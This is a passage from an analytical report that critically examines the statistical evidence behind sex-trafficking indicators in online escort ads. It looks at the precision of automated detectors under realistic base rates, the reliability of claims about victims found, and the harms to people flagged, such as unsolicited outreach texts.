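Lugo-Graulich's team started from closed police and prosecution files in California, Georgia, Texas and Nebraska. They read the police reports and interview transcripts in each file and decided whether the facts met the federal definition of trafficking, whatever the final charge. For example, they counted the case of a man who had kept all of a woman's earnings and beaten her, although he pleaded guilty only to promoting prostitution. They made two exceptions. They did not count people who traded sex for food or a bed as trafficked if nobody else was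 in control, even where the law would treat them as victims. They also treated the ads of a trafficker's "bottom" differently. A bottom helps to run the operation and has typically been a victim in the past. Where the team could tell a bottom's ads from the victims' ads, they did not count the bottom's ads as trafficking, even though they counted the case.

The team then used the phone numbers in each file to find the matching ads. They removed near-identical copies and took a random sample of 30 ads from any case that had more, so that a few big networks would not dominate. (One trafficker's case had 896 ads in 52 cities.)

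The 27 hypotheses they tested came from earlier research, from fieldwork, and from discussions with three groups: police and victim advocates, trafficking survivors, and sex workers. The groups often disagreed about what a phrase meant. When they did, the team coded it the way police read it, to test the assumptions investigators use.

The study's main analysis covers only 75 of its 318 cases. Of the 318, 204 are phone numbers collected by another researcher, Greg DeAngelo, usually with one ad each. These are massage ads, which the team analysed separately. The other files contain 1,263 escort ads, of which 964 came from trafficking cases, 108 from non-trafficking cases and 191 from cases the team could not classify. The team excluded the unclassified ads and those with missing information, which left 853 ads for the main analysis.

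That analysis is a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of trafficking when the other features stay the same. The team clustered the results by case, so that 30 ads from one trafficker did not count as 30 independent pieces of evidence. They also weighted each state by the number of possible cases reported to the national trafficking hotline, which made ads from California count more and ads from Nebraska count less.

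### What "almost 12 times" means

Four features predicted trafficking, and two predicted its absence.

| Feature of the ad | Share of trafficking ads | Share of other ads | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured phone number | 20.4% | 3.7% | 12.7 | 2.0–79 |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6.5 | 1.7–25 |
| Suggestions of youth | 42.6% | 34.3% | 5.8 | 1.7–20 |
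| Assurances of trustworthiness | 25.9% | 18.5% | 5.7 | 1.3–25.5 |
| Signs of movement between places | 34.3% | 61.1% | 0.29 | 0.10–0.80 |
| Available 24/7 | 10.9% | 15.7% | 0.08 | 0.02–0.43 |

The ranges are calculated from the bracketed figures beside each odds ratio in the study, assuming these are standard errors. The study's significance levels are consistent with this assumption.

An obscured phone number has letters, spaces or emojis among its digits to defeat scrapers. Assurances of trustworthiness include "discreet", "no bait and switch" and "100% independent", which, taken literally, means the advertiser works for no one else.

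The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. About 201 of the escort ads with a known outcome had an obscured number, and 197 of those were trafficking ads, so the odds were 197 to 4, or about 49 to 1. Among the 871 ads with a plain number, the odds were 767 to 104, or about 7.4 to 1. The odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, which is 6.7. In the regression, which also accounts for the other features and the state weights, the odds ratio is 12.7.

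The probability of trafficking rose much less than twelvefold, from 88% for ads with a plain number to 98% for ads with an obscured one.

An odds ratio of 12.7 means close to "12 times as likely" only when trafficking is rare. If an ad with a plain number has a 1% chance of being a trafficking ad, an otherwise identical ad with an obscured number has a chance of about 11%. If the first ad's chance is 50%, the second's is 93%, and if the first's is 90%, the second's is 99%.

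The published wording is also somewhat confusing. Lugo-Graulich's team subtract one from each odds ratio, because odds that are 12.7 times as high have increased by 11.7 times. This gives "almost 12 times" for phone numbers, "over five times" for ethnicity and "over four times" for youth and trustworthiness. The National Institute of Justice repeats these figures in its summary as if they were changes in likelihood. Its statement that language about movement was "70% less likely" to go with trafficking also refers to odds. In the sample, 83% of the ads with signs of movement were trafficking ads, compared with 94% of the ads without them. The study's own summary says round-the-clock availability made trafficking 10% less likely, but the odds ratio of 0.08 means that the odds fell by more than 90%.

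### A comparison group of 108 ads

Only four ads in the comparison group (3.7%) had obscured numbers. If there had been eight, the simple odds ratio would have fallen from 6.7 to 3.2. The range in the table is wide because this count is so small, and the data are consistent with anything from a doubling of the odds of trafficking to a 79-fold increase.

The 108 ads are also not independent of one another. Each case could contribute up to 30 ads, so they could come from as few as four cases. The regression used them to estimate the effects of 14 features. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten examples of the rarer outcome for each feature, which would be 140 ads here.

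Some of the estimates depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. Suggestions of youth appeared in 43% of trafficking ads and 34% of the others, a simple odds ratio of 1.4, but the regression gives an adjusted ratio of 5.8. For trustworthiness, the simple ratio is 1.5 and the adjusted one 5.7. Adjustment can reveal a real effect that other features were hiding, but it can also exaggerate the influence of a few unusual ads, especially when ads from one state carry much more weight than those from another. The results for phone numbers, ethnicity and movement are easier to believe because the raw shares already differ widely.

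Trustworthiness is also open to doubt because the team took the idea from their fieldwork rather than from earlier research, and may have noticed the pattern in some of the same cases they later used to test it. But the massage ads show a similar difference, with such language in 31% of trafficking ads and 2% of the rest.

The labels are better than an expert's suspicion, but they mostly apply to cases and phone numbers rather than to each person in an ad. The man who pleaded guilty to promoting prostitution had one identified victim and two other women working for him who were not trafficked, and the team could not tell which ads belonged to which woman. The victim had also worked independently for about nine months between two periods under his control. Some ads labelled as trafficking may therefore have been posted freely. Errors like these usually make two groups look more alike, so the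 true differences could be larger than the study found.

How police found the comparison ads matters more. These ads also came from police investigations, and officers at every site said they routinely ran stings in which they called any ad with a young-looking person in the photo. These stings usually turned up little trafficking.

Suppose a tenth of trafficking ads and a tenth of other sex ads show someone who looks young. Police learn of 100 trafficking ads through tips from relatives and hotel staff, and ten of these show someone who looks young. Police then call the numbers in 20 other ads because the people pictured look young, and find no victims. In the combined files, 10% of the trafficking ads and 100% of the others show someone who looks young. A researcher using these files would conclude that looking young is a strong sign of *not* being trafficked, even though it is equally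 common in both kinds of ad.

In the real study, young-looking photos were three to four times as common in non-trafficking and unclassified ads as in trafficking ads, a finding the National Institute of Justice highlights in a sidebar. But the team could see a photo in only 19 of the non-trafficking ads, and five of those looked young. Because of the small number and the effect of the stings, the result provides almost no evidence about young-looking photos in general. The poor yield of the stings is better evidence that officers should not rely on such photos.

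Lugo-Graulich's team acknowledge that police selection affects the data and urge particular caution about suggestions of youth. Because officers look for ads that suggest youth, the team expect selection to make this indicator appear stronger than it is. But if such ads entered the files mainly through failed stings, selection would have made it appear weaker. It is impossible to tell which effect is larger without knowing how each case began.

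### Massage ads and the missing replication

The two strongest predictors did not distinguish trafficking ads from other ads for massage. Phone numbers were obscured in 9% of the trafficking ads and 10% of the rest, and ethnicity was stated in 44% of the trafficking ads and 49% of the rest. The team suggest that massage parlours present themselves as legitimate businesses and so have no reason to hide a phone number. A detector trained on escort ads could not safely be used on massage ads.

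Even this comparison may partly reflect differences between states. DeAngelo's collection supplied only one or two non-trafficking ads for each of its three states, New York, Oregon and New Mexico. Most of the 36 non-trafficking ads in the massage sample must therefore come from the other four states, while most of the trafficking ads come from DeAngelo's three.

DeAngelo's full collection holds phone numbers associated with more than 41,000 confirmed victims but only a small number of ads known to be harmless. More police data would mainly add trafficking cases. Lugo-Graulich's team recommend working with sex workers' organisations to collect more ads known to be harmless.

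As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the study. Lugo-Graulich released the research data in *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads, 7 U.S. states, 2013-2020* (2024) and described the work as exploratory. The National Institute of Justice says the results "require replication". The closest thing to an independent check is a 2016 analysis by the consultancy TGG Group, which found that the people it classed as traffickers or victims travelled less than other sex workers. This agrees with the study's result for movement, but TGG Group inferred travel from area codes, and Lugo-Graulich's team point out that traffickers often buy a disposable phone in each city.

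The findings went into practice without a second study. The Justice Research and Statistics Association's *A Guidebook for Law Enforcement and Prosecutors* presents the predictive indicators for use in investigations and in court. The National Institute of Justice also writes that police can now use ads to generate leads "while reducing false positive identifications". The study did not test that claim, though it is a reasonable hope. To test it, police would have to choose some new ads by the four indicators and others by the old red flags, then compare how many victims they found in each group.

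Most of the ads also predate the closure of Backpage in 2018. Many sites now make advertisers tick boxes instead of writing their own text, which leaves less room to hide a phone number or promise discretion.

### What happened to the familiar red flags

Movement and constant availability had the opposite of the expected association with trafficking. The other indicators that failed include a stated age under 23, restrictions on clients, a listed price, and more than one woman in the ad. "In-calls only" and similar language was statistically significant in the main model, with an odds ratio of 3.2, but the result changed when the team varied the analysis, and they advise against using it.

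These failures surprised survivors and police, but the sex workers had predicted many of them. They had explained that working indoors on their own premises is safer than visiting a stranger, that friends travel together for protection and split the hotel bill, and that the word "new" attracts customers.

Their explanations fit the results, but features that were not statistically significant may still have an effect. The odds ratio for an ad with more than one woman was 3.1, with a range from about 0.7 to 14, so the feature could slightly lower the odds of trafficking or raise them a great deal. The range for restrictions on clients was 0.6 to 9. A study with so few comparison ads would miss many real effects of moderate size.

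For example, emojis that police associate with youth, such as cherries, sweets and bows, appeared in 28% of the trafficking ads that had emojis and 7% (four ads) of the non-trafficking ads that did. The difference was not significant after adjustment, and the team conclude that emojis are simply a marketing tool. There are too few ads to support that conclusion or the opposite one.

Trafficking victims were on average 2.7 years younger than their ads claimed, while other sex workers were slightly older than theirs claimed. As a result, the average stated age was 24 in the trafficking ads and 22 in the others. An officer who looked for low stated ages would have tended to pick ads that did not involve trafficking.

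In January 2026, the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's software still counted "new to the area", a sign of movement, as a warning sign in British ads. The American study's movement category is broad. Of the 521 ads in it, 343 had an out-of-state phone number or reference, and only 68 had the exact words "new in town". The study's figures for individual phrases allow a rough comparison. "New in town" appeared about 6.5 times per 100 trafficking ads and about 7 times per 100 other ads. Mentions of travel to several places appeared about 4 times per 100 trafficking ads and 27 times per 100 others.

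The low odds ratio for movement is therefore largely due to people who announced a tour, and perhaps to a few sex workers with many ads each. It does not show that "new in town" is a sign of independence. The phrase was about equally common in both groups, so it was useless as a warning sign, at least in this sample.

Irena's invented ad, written by a flatmate, shows how much the choice of evidence matters. It scored one point short of high risk on the police checklist STIM, with three points for each indicator. In the American model, "discreet" multiplies the odds of trafficking by 5.7 and "just arrived in town" multiplies them by 0.29, for a combined factor of 1.7. Including the unreliable estimate for "in-calls only" would raise this to 5.4. The model does not cover the third-person wording or the broken English, because neither was among the 27 hypotheses. The team had too little price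 information to test whether low prices matter.

### Counting indicators

Many studies, and the Commissioner's analysis, count the indicators in each ad. The practice goes back at least to *Detection of Domestic Human Trafficking Indicators and Movement Trends* (Ibanez and Suthers, 2014), which used online ads to trace the circuits along which traffickers move their victims. Of 1,436 ads from Hawaii, 82% had at least one indicator and 15% had four or more.

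An indicator that most ads carry does little to narrow the search for trafficking. Suppose that 4% of the Hawaiian ads involved trafficking and, in the best case for this method, that all of those ads had an indicator. Of every 100 ads, 82 would be flagged, and 4 of those 82 would involve trafficking. Flagging would raise the chance of finding a victim only from 4% to 4.9%.

The same limit applies to any indicator. If a share *s* of all ads has a feature and a share *b* involves trafficking, the chance that an ad with the feature involves trafficking is at most *b*/*s*. A feature found in 70% of ads can therefore raise the chance by a factor of at most 1.43, even if every victim's ad has it. In that case, its absence might still be useful, because an officer could set aside the 30% of ads without it.

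Giommoni's earlier study of 17,362 British ads, collected from a single site in February 2020, used an indicator of this kind. About 71% of the ads offered services that the researchers classed as risky or violent, such as sex without a condom. Clients pay extra for unprotected sex, so independent sex workers have a reason to offer it too. About 28% of the ads offered in-calls only, and two-thirds of those also offered a risky or violent service. The other eight indicators were rare. For example, 141 ads shared a phone number with another woman's ad, and 12 used "we", "she" or "they" in a way that suggested someone else had written them.

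About four-fifths of these British ads had at least one indicator, as in Hawaii. But fewer than one in a thousand had four or more, compared with 15% of the Hawaiian ads, and none had five of the ten. When the Commissioner's list of 16 indicators was applied to British ads six years later, 39% had four or more.

The 2020 and 2026 figures for British sites came from different sites and different lists of indicators, so they do not show that trafficking went from almost absent to rampant. Counts are higher when the listed features are more common in ads. Adding "mentions a price" to a list would raise the score of almost every ad on some sites without any change in who was being trafficked. The Commissioner's figure of 59% with three or more indicators has the same problem.

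Counting indicators also means treating every indicator as evidence of trafficking and giving each the same weight. Suppose one ad mentions a tour, constant availability, in-calls and a price, and another has an obscured phone number and names the woman's ethnicity. The first has four supposed indicators and the second has two, so an officer using the count would pursue the first. Multiplying the American odds ratios gives about 0.07 for the first and 83 for the second. The ranges are too wide to take these products literally, but they rank the ads in the opposite order.

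Weighting the indicators would solve this problem if researchers derived the weights by comparing victims' ads with other sex ads. When practitioners set the weights by judging how serious each indicator seems, a feature common in touring sex workers' ads can still receive a high score.

### How much the ads reveal

Giommoni argues that nobody can tell exploiters' ads from those of independent sex workers because both groups write for the same customers. The American results count against the strongest version of this claim, since trafficking ads named an ethnicity three times as often as other ads and obscured the phone number more than five times as often.

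The phone number is the less surprising of the two, because scrambling it does not attract customers. Advertisers do it to hide from the police, even though it makes calling slightly harder, and a trafficker who faces years in prison has more reason to accept that drawback. Traffickers may stop scrambling numbers, since the guidebook that recommends the indicator is public. About 80% of the trafficking ads had a plain number, so a detector that relied on this feature alone would miss most of them.

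Sex ads use ethnicity to attract buyers, so the argument from competition would predict no difference in its use. The difference could arise because traffickers actually market women by race more often, or because police in these states were more likely to look for trafficking among women of particular backgrounds. In either case, a detector would give a higher score to any woman whose ad says that she is Black, Latina or Asian.

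The study gives little support to the familiar red flags. Two of them, movement and constant availability, appeared more often in the comparison ads than in the trafficking ads. The study could not confirm most of the others, though with only 108 comparison ads it could not refute them either. Still, anyone who sends police to a stranger's door because of a red flag should have some evidence that it indicates trafficking.

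Supporters of scanning increasingly rely on patterns across many ads, which the study barely tested. It found that 22% of trafficking ads and 13% of the others appeared in more than one location. The odds ratio was 3.1, with a range from about 0.8 to 12, which is promising but too uncertain to use. The study did not include the payment and login records that only the websites hold.

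## How often a flag is right

A detector's published precision, the share of its flags that were correct, depends on the software, on what the testers counted as correct, and on how many of the test ads were positive, meaning that they carried the label the detector was looking for. Flagging ads at random would give a precision of 50% if half of the ads were positive, but only 1% if 1% were. A precision of 85% is therefore more impressive on a sample with few positives than on one with many.

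### Published scores

| System | What counted as a correct flag | Positives in the test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network, text and images | An annotator found the ad suspicious | 32% | 71.4% | 62.2% |
| 2017 network, text only | Same | 32% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Human, for comparison | Same | 32% | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| 2019 network, text only | Same | 33% | about 77% | about 64% |
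| InfoShield (2021), Trafficking-10k | Same | 33% | 84.8% | 50.7% |
| InfoShield (2021), second dataset | Experts had labelled the ad as trafficking | 32% | 85.4% | 99.8% |
| 2025 language models | Two texts came from the same group of linked ads | 20% | none given | shown in charts |
| 2026 job-ad classifier, paper's text | The phone number was also on an escort site | not stated | 99% | 94% |
| 2026 job-ad classifier, paper's table | Same | not stated | 96% | 99% |

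For the 2019 network, Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 81.8%, or 77.2% when suspicious and other ads carry equal weight. The precision and recall in the table follow from those two figures and the 33% share of positives.

None of these scores measures agreement with the findings of an investigation. For InfoShield's second dataset, Lee and colleagues say only that domain experts supplied the labels. Its 50,985 trafficking ads apparently came from 96 massage parlours, an average of about 530 each. InfoShield looks for repeated text, so it would easily find these ads, which helps to explain its recall of 99.8%.

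Only the scores on Trafficking-10k, a set of ads that annotators rated for suspicion, are roughly comparable. On these ads, the 2017 network had 71% precision and 62% recall, while InfoShield had 85% precision and 51% recall in 2021. InfoShield's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was slightly lower (63.5 against 66.5), but InfoShield needed no labelled examples.

The share of positives also matters for the 2025 models from Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues, which look for texts posted by the same advertiser. Suppose an archive holds ten texts from each of 1,000 advertisers. That makes about 50 million possible pairs, of which only 45,000 come from the same advertiser. A model that recognised 95% of those pairs and wrongly linked 1% of the rest would produce about 43,000 correct links and 500,000 wrong ones. The researchers avoid much of this problem when they break up large groups of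 ads, because they compare only texts that already have an image in common. Nobody knows how many of those pairs come from the same advertiser, but the share is surely much higher than one in a thousand.

### Did InfoShield make any mistakes?

Route Fifty's *Algorithm Analyzes Escort Ads to Detect Human Trafficking* (2022) reported that InfoShield had a precision of 85% and that its developers "did not report any false positives". These statements contradict each other, since a precision of 85% means 15 of every 100 flags were wrong.

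In the original paper, 3,360 of the 10,265 ads in Trafficking-10k were labeled suspicious. InfoShield flagged about 1,700 of these and about 300 without that label. In the second dataset it flagged nearly 60,000 ads, about 8,700 of them wrongly. Lee and colleagues write that they want to avoid giving police false positives "at all costs", which a reader could mistake for a claim that there were none.

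McGill University's press release about the same work, *Using online ads to spot human trafficking*, gives the 85% figure and describes the test data as containing ads that traffickers had placed. However, the labels in Trafficking-10k record only suspicion of trafficking.

Some of the 300 errors may reflect inconsistent labels. About 12% of the ads in Trafficking-10k are exact copies of another ad, and Lee and colleagues found that 40% of these copies had conflicting labels. If an annotator called one copy suspicious and another harmless, InfoShield would flag both, and one of the flags would count as an error.

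### How precision changes with the base rate

Researchers often test detectors on samples with a much higher share of positives than a real website would have. If a detector's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its flags will be correct on the real website than in the test.

Suppose a site has *N* ads and a share *b* of them are positive. The detector flags a share *r* of the positive ads (its recall) and a share *f* of the negative ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore makes *brN* correct flags and (1 − *b*)*fN* wrong ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

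precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the ads on the new site resemble those in the test, *r* and *f* should stay about the same. Precision will still fall as *b* falls, because there are fewer positive ads to find and more negative ones to flag by mistake.

Papers on these detectors rarely report *f*, but the same equation gives it. If the detector had precision *p* on a test sample with a share *b*<sub>0</sub> of positives, then

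*f* = *r* × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *b*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *b*<sub>0</sub>)

**The 2026 job-ad classifier.** Zhou and colleagues report a precision of 99% and a recall of 94%, but their text does not say which test sample produced these figures. If half the ads in the sample were risky, then in 1,000 ads the classifier would flag 470 of the 500 risky ones and, to have a precision of 99%, about 4.7 of the 500 safe ones. That makes *f* about 0.95%.

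In the full collection, 3.3% of the unique ads had the risky label. At that rate, among 10,000 ads, the classifier would correctly flag 310 of the 330 risky ads and wrongly flag 92 of the 9,670 safe ones. Thus 310 of its 402 flags would be correct, a precision of 77%. If only 1% of the ads were risky, it would flag 94 ads correctly and 94 wrongly, a precision of 50%.

The result depends heavily on how one reads the published figures, which are inconsistent. The main table gives an F1 of 0.96, which matches the precision and recall in the text better than those in the table. But the table's accuracy of 94% is lower than the text's precision and recall imply. They would give an accuracy of about 97% if half the ads in the sample were risky, and about 99% if 20% were.

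The figures in the text would match that accuracy if they described the *safe* ads in the sample with 20% risky ads. Zhou and colleagues say the figures describe the risky ads, so this reading is only a guess, but it would make a large difference.

| Reading of the published figures | False-positive rate | Precision if 3.3% are risky | Precision if 1% are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 94%, sample 20% risky | 0.24% | 93% | 80% |
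| 99% and 94%, sample 50% risky | 0.95% | 77% | 50% |
| 96% and 99%, sample 50% risky | 4.1% | 45% | 20% |
| 99% and 94% describe the safe ads, sample 20% risky | 6.0% | 35% | 14% |

If 3.3% of the ads on a job board with a million ads were risky, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,300 ads on the most favourable reading and 58,000 on the least favourable. A count of its correct and wrong decisions for each label would remove the uncertainty.

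**The 2017 text-only network.** The figures from Tong and colleagues are easier to check. They report that a program which gave every test ad the more common label would have been right 68.2% of the time, so 31.8% of the ads were positive. With a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 62.3%, *f* is

0.623 × (0.302/0.698) × (0.318/0.682) = 12.6%

These figures imply an accuracy of 79.4%, close to the 78.8% in the paper.

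If only 1% of 10,000 ads were positive, the network would flag 62 of the 100 positive ads and 1,244 of the 9,900 others, giving a precision of about 5%. The task itself is part of the difficulty, since the human in the same test would have managed only about 7%.

The base rates of 1% and 3.3% are illustrations and not estimates of how common trafficking is.

The formula also works badly for InfoShield, because InfoShield's false-positive rate depends on how many ads it searches. In a random sample of 10,000 ads, it could match Irena's ad with Dana's only if both happened to be included, whereas a complete archive always contains both. In actual use, InfoShield would therefore probably find more trafficking than in the test, but also flag more independent workers.

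### From the label to the crime

The formula gives the chance that a flagged ad has the right *label*. A police officer wants to know the chance that it involves trafficking, which requires a second step:

chance of trafficking = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

Here *p* is the precision on the site in question, *t* is the share of correctly flagged ads that involve trafficking, and *u* is the share of wrongly flagged ads that do. Nobody has measured *t* or *u* for any system in the table of scores.

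The job-ad classifier has a precision of 77%. If *u* is zero, for simplicity, a flag would be right about trafficking 39% of the time if half of the job ads with a phone number on an escort site were recruiting people for trafficking, and 8% of the time if a tenth were.

The high share of suspicious ads in the 2017 network's data limits how large *t* can be. Tong's team drew the ads at random, and about a third looked suspicious. The network's precision in predicting suspicion should therefore stay near 70% on the sites they sampled. But if 1% of the sampled ads involved trafficking, at most about 3% of the suspicious ones could have.

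Among 10,000 ads, the text-only network would flag about 2,840, and annotators would find some 1,980 of these suspicious, which is the published 70%. Suppose that all 100 trafficking ads looked suspicious and that the network found the usual 62% of them. Then 62 of the same 2,840 flags, or 2.2%, would be right about trafficking, compared with 1% for an officer who chose ads at random.

The annotators also had doubts about most of the ads they placed on the "likely" side of their scale, rating only 13% of them above "weakly likely". If only those 13% involved trafficking, and the network flagged them as often as the others on that side, its flags would be right about 9% of the time.

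The label can also make a detector look worse than it is. If traffickers write ordinary ads, as Giommoni argues, annotators will have marked some victims' ads as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those ads would be charged with false positives. Because neither *t* nor *u* has been measured, it is impossible to say which error is larger.

### Victims found

In 2017 the actor Ashton Kutcher, speaking for the child-protection charity Thorn, told the US Senate that the charity's software had identified over 6,000 trafficking victims in six months, 2,000 of them minors. Kjellgren (2022), in *Good Tech, Bad Tech*, asks how anyone could be certain of such a number when trafficking is so hard to investigate, and whether the people counted would call themselves victims.

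The question is most pressing for the 4,000 adults, because proof of age is not enough to count them as victims.

Thorn's later figures focus on children. Its *2021 Impact Report* (2024) reports 3,977 children identified in 2021 and 24,366 in total. *The Spotlight Tool; A Force for Change*, by Dressember, a charity that helped Thorn build Spotlight, reports nearly 5,500 child victims and nearly 6,500 traffickers, and says the tool assisted in more than 25,000 cases in 2019.

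Dressember's figures come from a survey of Spotlight's users, just over 20% of whom reported results. The charity is confident that the true numbers are higher, which is plausible because some of the officers who did not reply must also have found children. But officers with a success to report may be more likely to reply, so multiplying the figures by five would not give a reliable total. Two officers in different states who looked for the same girl could also both report her, and she would then be counted twice.

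"Helped to identify" can cover different contributions. An officer might use Spotlight to find the current hotel of a missing girl whose name and photo were already on file. Another might open an ad only because the software had ranked it as high risk, and discover a child nobody was looking for. Both are good uses of the tool, but only the second is evidence that a risk score can find unknown victims. Spotlight offers both searching and scoring, so a combined total cannot show how many children were found through each feature.

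The total also cannot show how often the tool was wrong, because it does not include the number of flags. Finding five thousand children through 10,000 flags would be a very high success rate, but if it took ten million flags, almost every flag would have been wrong. The 22% obtained by dividing 5,500 victims by 25,000 cases is not Spotlight's precision, because a case may begin with a worried parent and involve hundreds of searches.

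The same gap affects the count of missing people that Marinus Analytics gave Congress, and the count of potential victims from operations that used lists of linked ads.

Thorn's newer totals don't answer the question either. The headline figures in Thorn's *2025 impact report* cover files processed, suspected abuse images, companies and the 1,046 agencies that use its tools for detecting child victims. (Spotlight is now a separate organisation.)

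No published evaluation appears to have followed a complete set of flags from one of these tools to established outcomes. Even a small study would add much to what is known. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen flags were confirmed cases, the precision would almost certainly lie between 6% and 15%. The hard part would be establishing the truth about the other 180 people without harming them.

### What police stings found

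The closest evidence to a field test comes from the United States, where police have long searched escort ads to choose cases for stings aimed at buyers of sex. According to the article in Police Chief Magazine, these stings typically found few victims relative to the number of ads searched, and unreliable red flags may be one reason.

The article gives no counts, so the officers could have found one victim per 20 ads or one per 2,000. They chose the ads by eye, so the finding does not measure how precise any software is. The finding is still a bad sign for programs that search for the same red flags, because a computer would apply them to many more ads without making them more accurate.

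The low yield is compatible with Lugo-Graulich's sample, in which 79% of ads came from trafficking cases. Lugo-Graulich collected the ads from case files, and an officer who searches 50 ads and finds nothing may never open a case.

The yield also depends on how police decide who is a victim. The count can be too low because a frightened victim may say she works by choice, and officers who believe her will record a correct flag as a mistake. Sergeant James Mackey, of a trafficking task force in Ohio, told the public radio station WCBE that fear and distrust during a sting make it hard to tell whether someone is being coerced.

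A count can also be too high. Ohio's attorney general has claimed that stings have rescued or identified 175 trafficking victims since 2020. WCBE asks whether some of these people were sex workers, and describes a woman who was arrested in a sting and later convicted of soliciting. Police announced that they had rescued 166 adult and 11 minor victims in Operation Reclaim and Rebuild, but gave few details. A commentary on the operation in the magazine Reason argues that police count anyone they find selling sex as a victim.

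Reason's commentary is openly critical of such operations, and its accusation may not apply to every force. Where it does apply, the number of victims rescued cannot be used to test a detector, because if every person selling sex counts as a victim, almost any flag on a genuine sex ad would count as correct. Even a program that picked these ads at random would have a precision close to 100%.

### When an unreliable list saves time

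Tool makers do not need every flag to be right. Thorn says it built Spotlight because there were too many ads for police to search by hand, and that the tool cuts the time needed to reach child victims by over 60%. The Justice Research and Statistics Association's guidebook for police similarly says that ads alone cannot show trafficking, but that more precise analysis of them may produce better leads.

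The 60% figure has changed little. Kutcher gave the same figure in 2017, and Thorn reported 61% for 2021. For a different product, which sorts images of child abuse, Thorn explains that an average saving of 32% is based on survey answers from 55 users. Users can judge fairly well whether a tool has made their work easier, but they will find it harder to estimate how long an investigation would have taken without it.

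Suppose that 1% of the ads on a site involve trafficking, and that 5% of the ads flagged by software do. An investigator would have to check an average of 100 ads chosen at random to find one that involves trafficking, but only 20 flagged ads. Using the flags cuts the number of ads to check by 80%, even though 19 of every 20 flags are wrong.

This holds only if the list is richer in trafficking than the site as a whole, and not merely richer in suspicious-looking ads.

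Working through the list of flags also makes sense only if the investigator has no better leads waiting. Suppose that each check takes four hours and that one tip in five from hospitals, relatives and hotel staff leads to a victim. Finding a victim then takes 20 hours from the tips and 80 from the list. A police unit with a backlog of such tips would find more victims by following them up first, and would still gain from checking the list afterward.

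Most of all, someone has to be able to tell a right flag from a wrong one quickly and safely. This is often possible when the search is for a missing child. An analyst can compare the photo in the ad with the one on file, look for a scar or a tattoo, and reject a poor match in minutes without contacting anyone. Software that gives the analyst 20 faces is very useful if one of them is the missing child.

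If a flagged adult is not already known to investigators, someone eventually has to call or visit to check. If 5% of flags are correct, police would contact 19 people who are not victims for each victim. If officers recognised only half of the victims they met, they would need 40 visits on average to find one.

Investigators who save time by checking only the flagged ads may miss suspicious ones. On Trafficking-10k, InfoShield left almost half of the suspicious ads unflagged. Lee and colleagues think police would accept this, because they rarely have time to pursue every case and would rather have a short list of real ones.

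The same researchers are less optimistic than some tool makers about lists with many errors. They write that false positives have led police to lose trust in earlier systems and abandon them. If a list is right 5% of the time, an officer who checks 20 ads has about a 36% chance of finding no victims, even though the list is right five times as often as picking ads at random.

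## What happens to the people flagged

The harm to a wrongly flagged person depends on whether the flag leads to a text message, a visit or an arrest. Some of the harms critics describe can be traced to an automated system. Others come from laws against selling sex, or from how police and border officers work. Better software cannot prevent these, because they would continue even if nobody ran a detector. Sex workers have good reason to fear a few more harms, but no documented case connects those to a flag.

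### A text message offering help

The mildest response to a flag is an offer of help that the recipient can ignore. Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach*, studied what happens when charities send such offers in bulk. They interviewed six developers of a North American texting platform, 17 representatives of 14 organisations that contact sex workers, and 24 people with experience of selling sex. Eleven of the 14 organisations used the platform, which the researchers refer to by a pseudonym.

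The platform scrapes sex ads and stores each phone number with the gender, age and location in the ad. A charity picks a group, such as women under 25 in one city, sends them all the same text, and manages any replies on a second screen. The paper describes no step that estimates which advertisers are trafficking victims. Anyone who places an ad can receive a text, so the share of recipients who are victims is the base rate in the selected group.

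One charity worker said that volunteers used to spend two hours contacting 25 people by hand and got at most one reply, or 4%. The platform can message hundreds of people with a few clicks, but only about 5% reply, including people who write back to refuse. The software greatly increased the number of messages without making people much more likely to answer.

Some of the sex workers found the contact intrusive. One felt the sender had compromised their privacy. Another received a message outside the working hours stated in their ad. The same person recalled an outreach worker who offered to help them get off drugs, although they were not taking any.

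Many charities kept texting after their first message went unanswered. Some described sending messages for three to six months before getting a reply, and one representative said they might or might not stop if a recipient asked them to. The charities saw persistence as a way to build trust, but each text also adds to the risk that someone else will see the messages on the recipient's phone. One interviewee had heard colleagues in massage parlours say, "If my boyfriend knew I did this, he would kill me."

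A text about leaving the sex trade could also reach the wrong person, even a stranger who has never sold sex. Charity workers noticed that phone numbers often changed hands and guessed that traffickers had taken the phones. The sex workers instead said that they shared phones, or rented numbers from an online service that later gave the same numbers to new customers.

Several interviewees also wondered whether the police were behind the messages. Most of the organisations said they would refer someone to the police only if that person turned out to be under 18. But the platform keeps a database of people who sell sex, mostly in places where this is a crime, and a court could order the platform's owners to hand it over.

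The unwanted messages are a harm that can be traced to an automated system, because software collected the phone numbers and let charities text far more people than volunteers could. Recipients also fear that a text could expose them to a violent partner or the police. Bhalerao and colleagues explain why this could happen but do not describe a case in which it did.

Almost all the sex workers interviewed had needed support at some point, such as money, housing, counselling, healthcare or advice on law and taxes. A few said they would welcome contact from an organisation, and some asked the interviewers for referrals. The interviewees mostly preferred help from other sex workers, with no religious message and no expectation that they would leave the trade.

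Most of the platform's customers were religious, and one representative described sending scripture in the first message. Some charities told the developers that recipients often asked for prayer, but the developers checked the conversations and found very few such requests, if any. One sex worker who had accepted help from a religious group found the group welcoming at first, then began to feel guilty about doing sex work.

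Bhalerao and colleagues conclude that the tool is ineffective, at best a source of spam and at worst a cause of harm on a large scale. They believe its benefits to adults do not justify its use. They would prefer charities to advertise their services on the sex sites, so that people who want help can get in touch. The charities' experience supports this, since all had more success with people who came through hotlines or referrals. The researchers presented their findings to the platform's owner and three charities, and found them only superficially willing to change.

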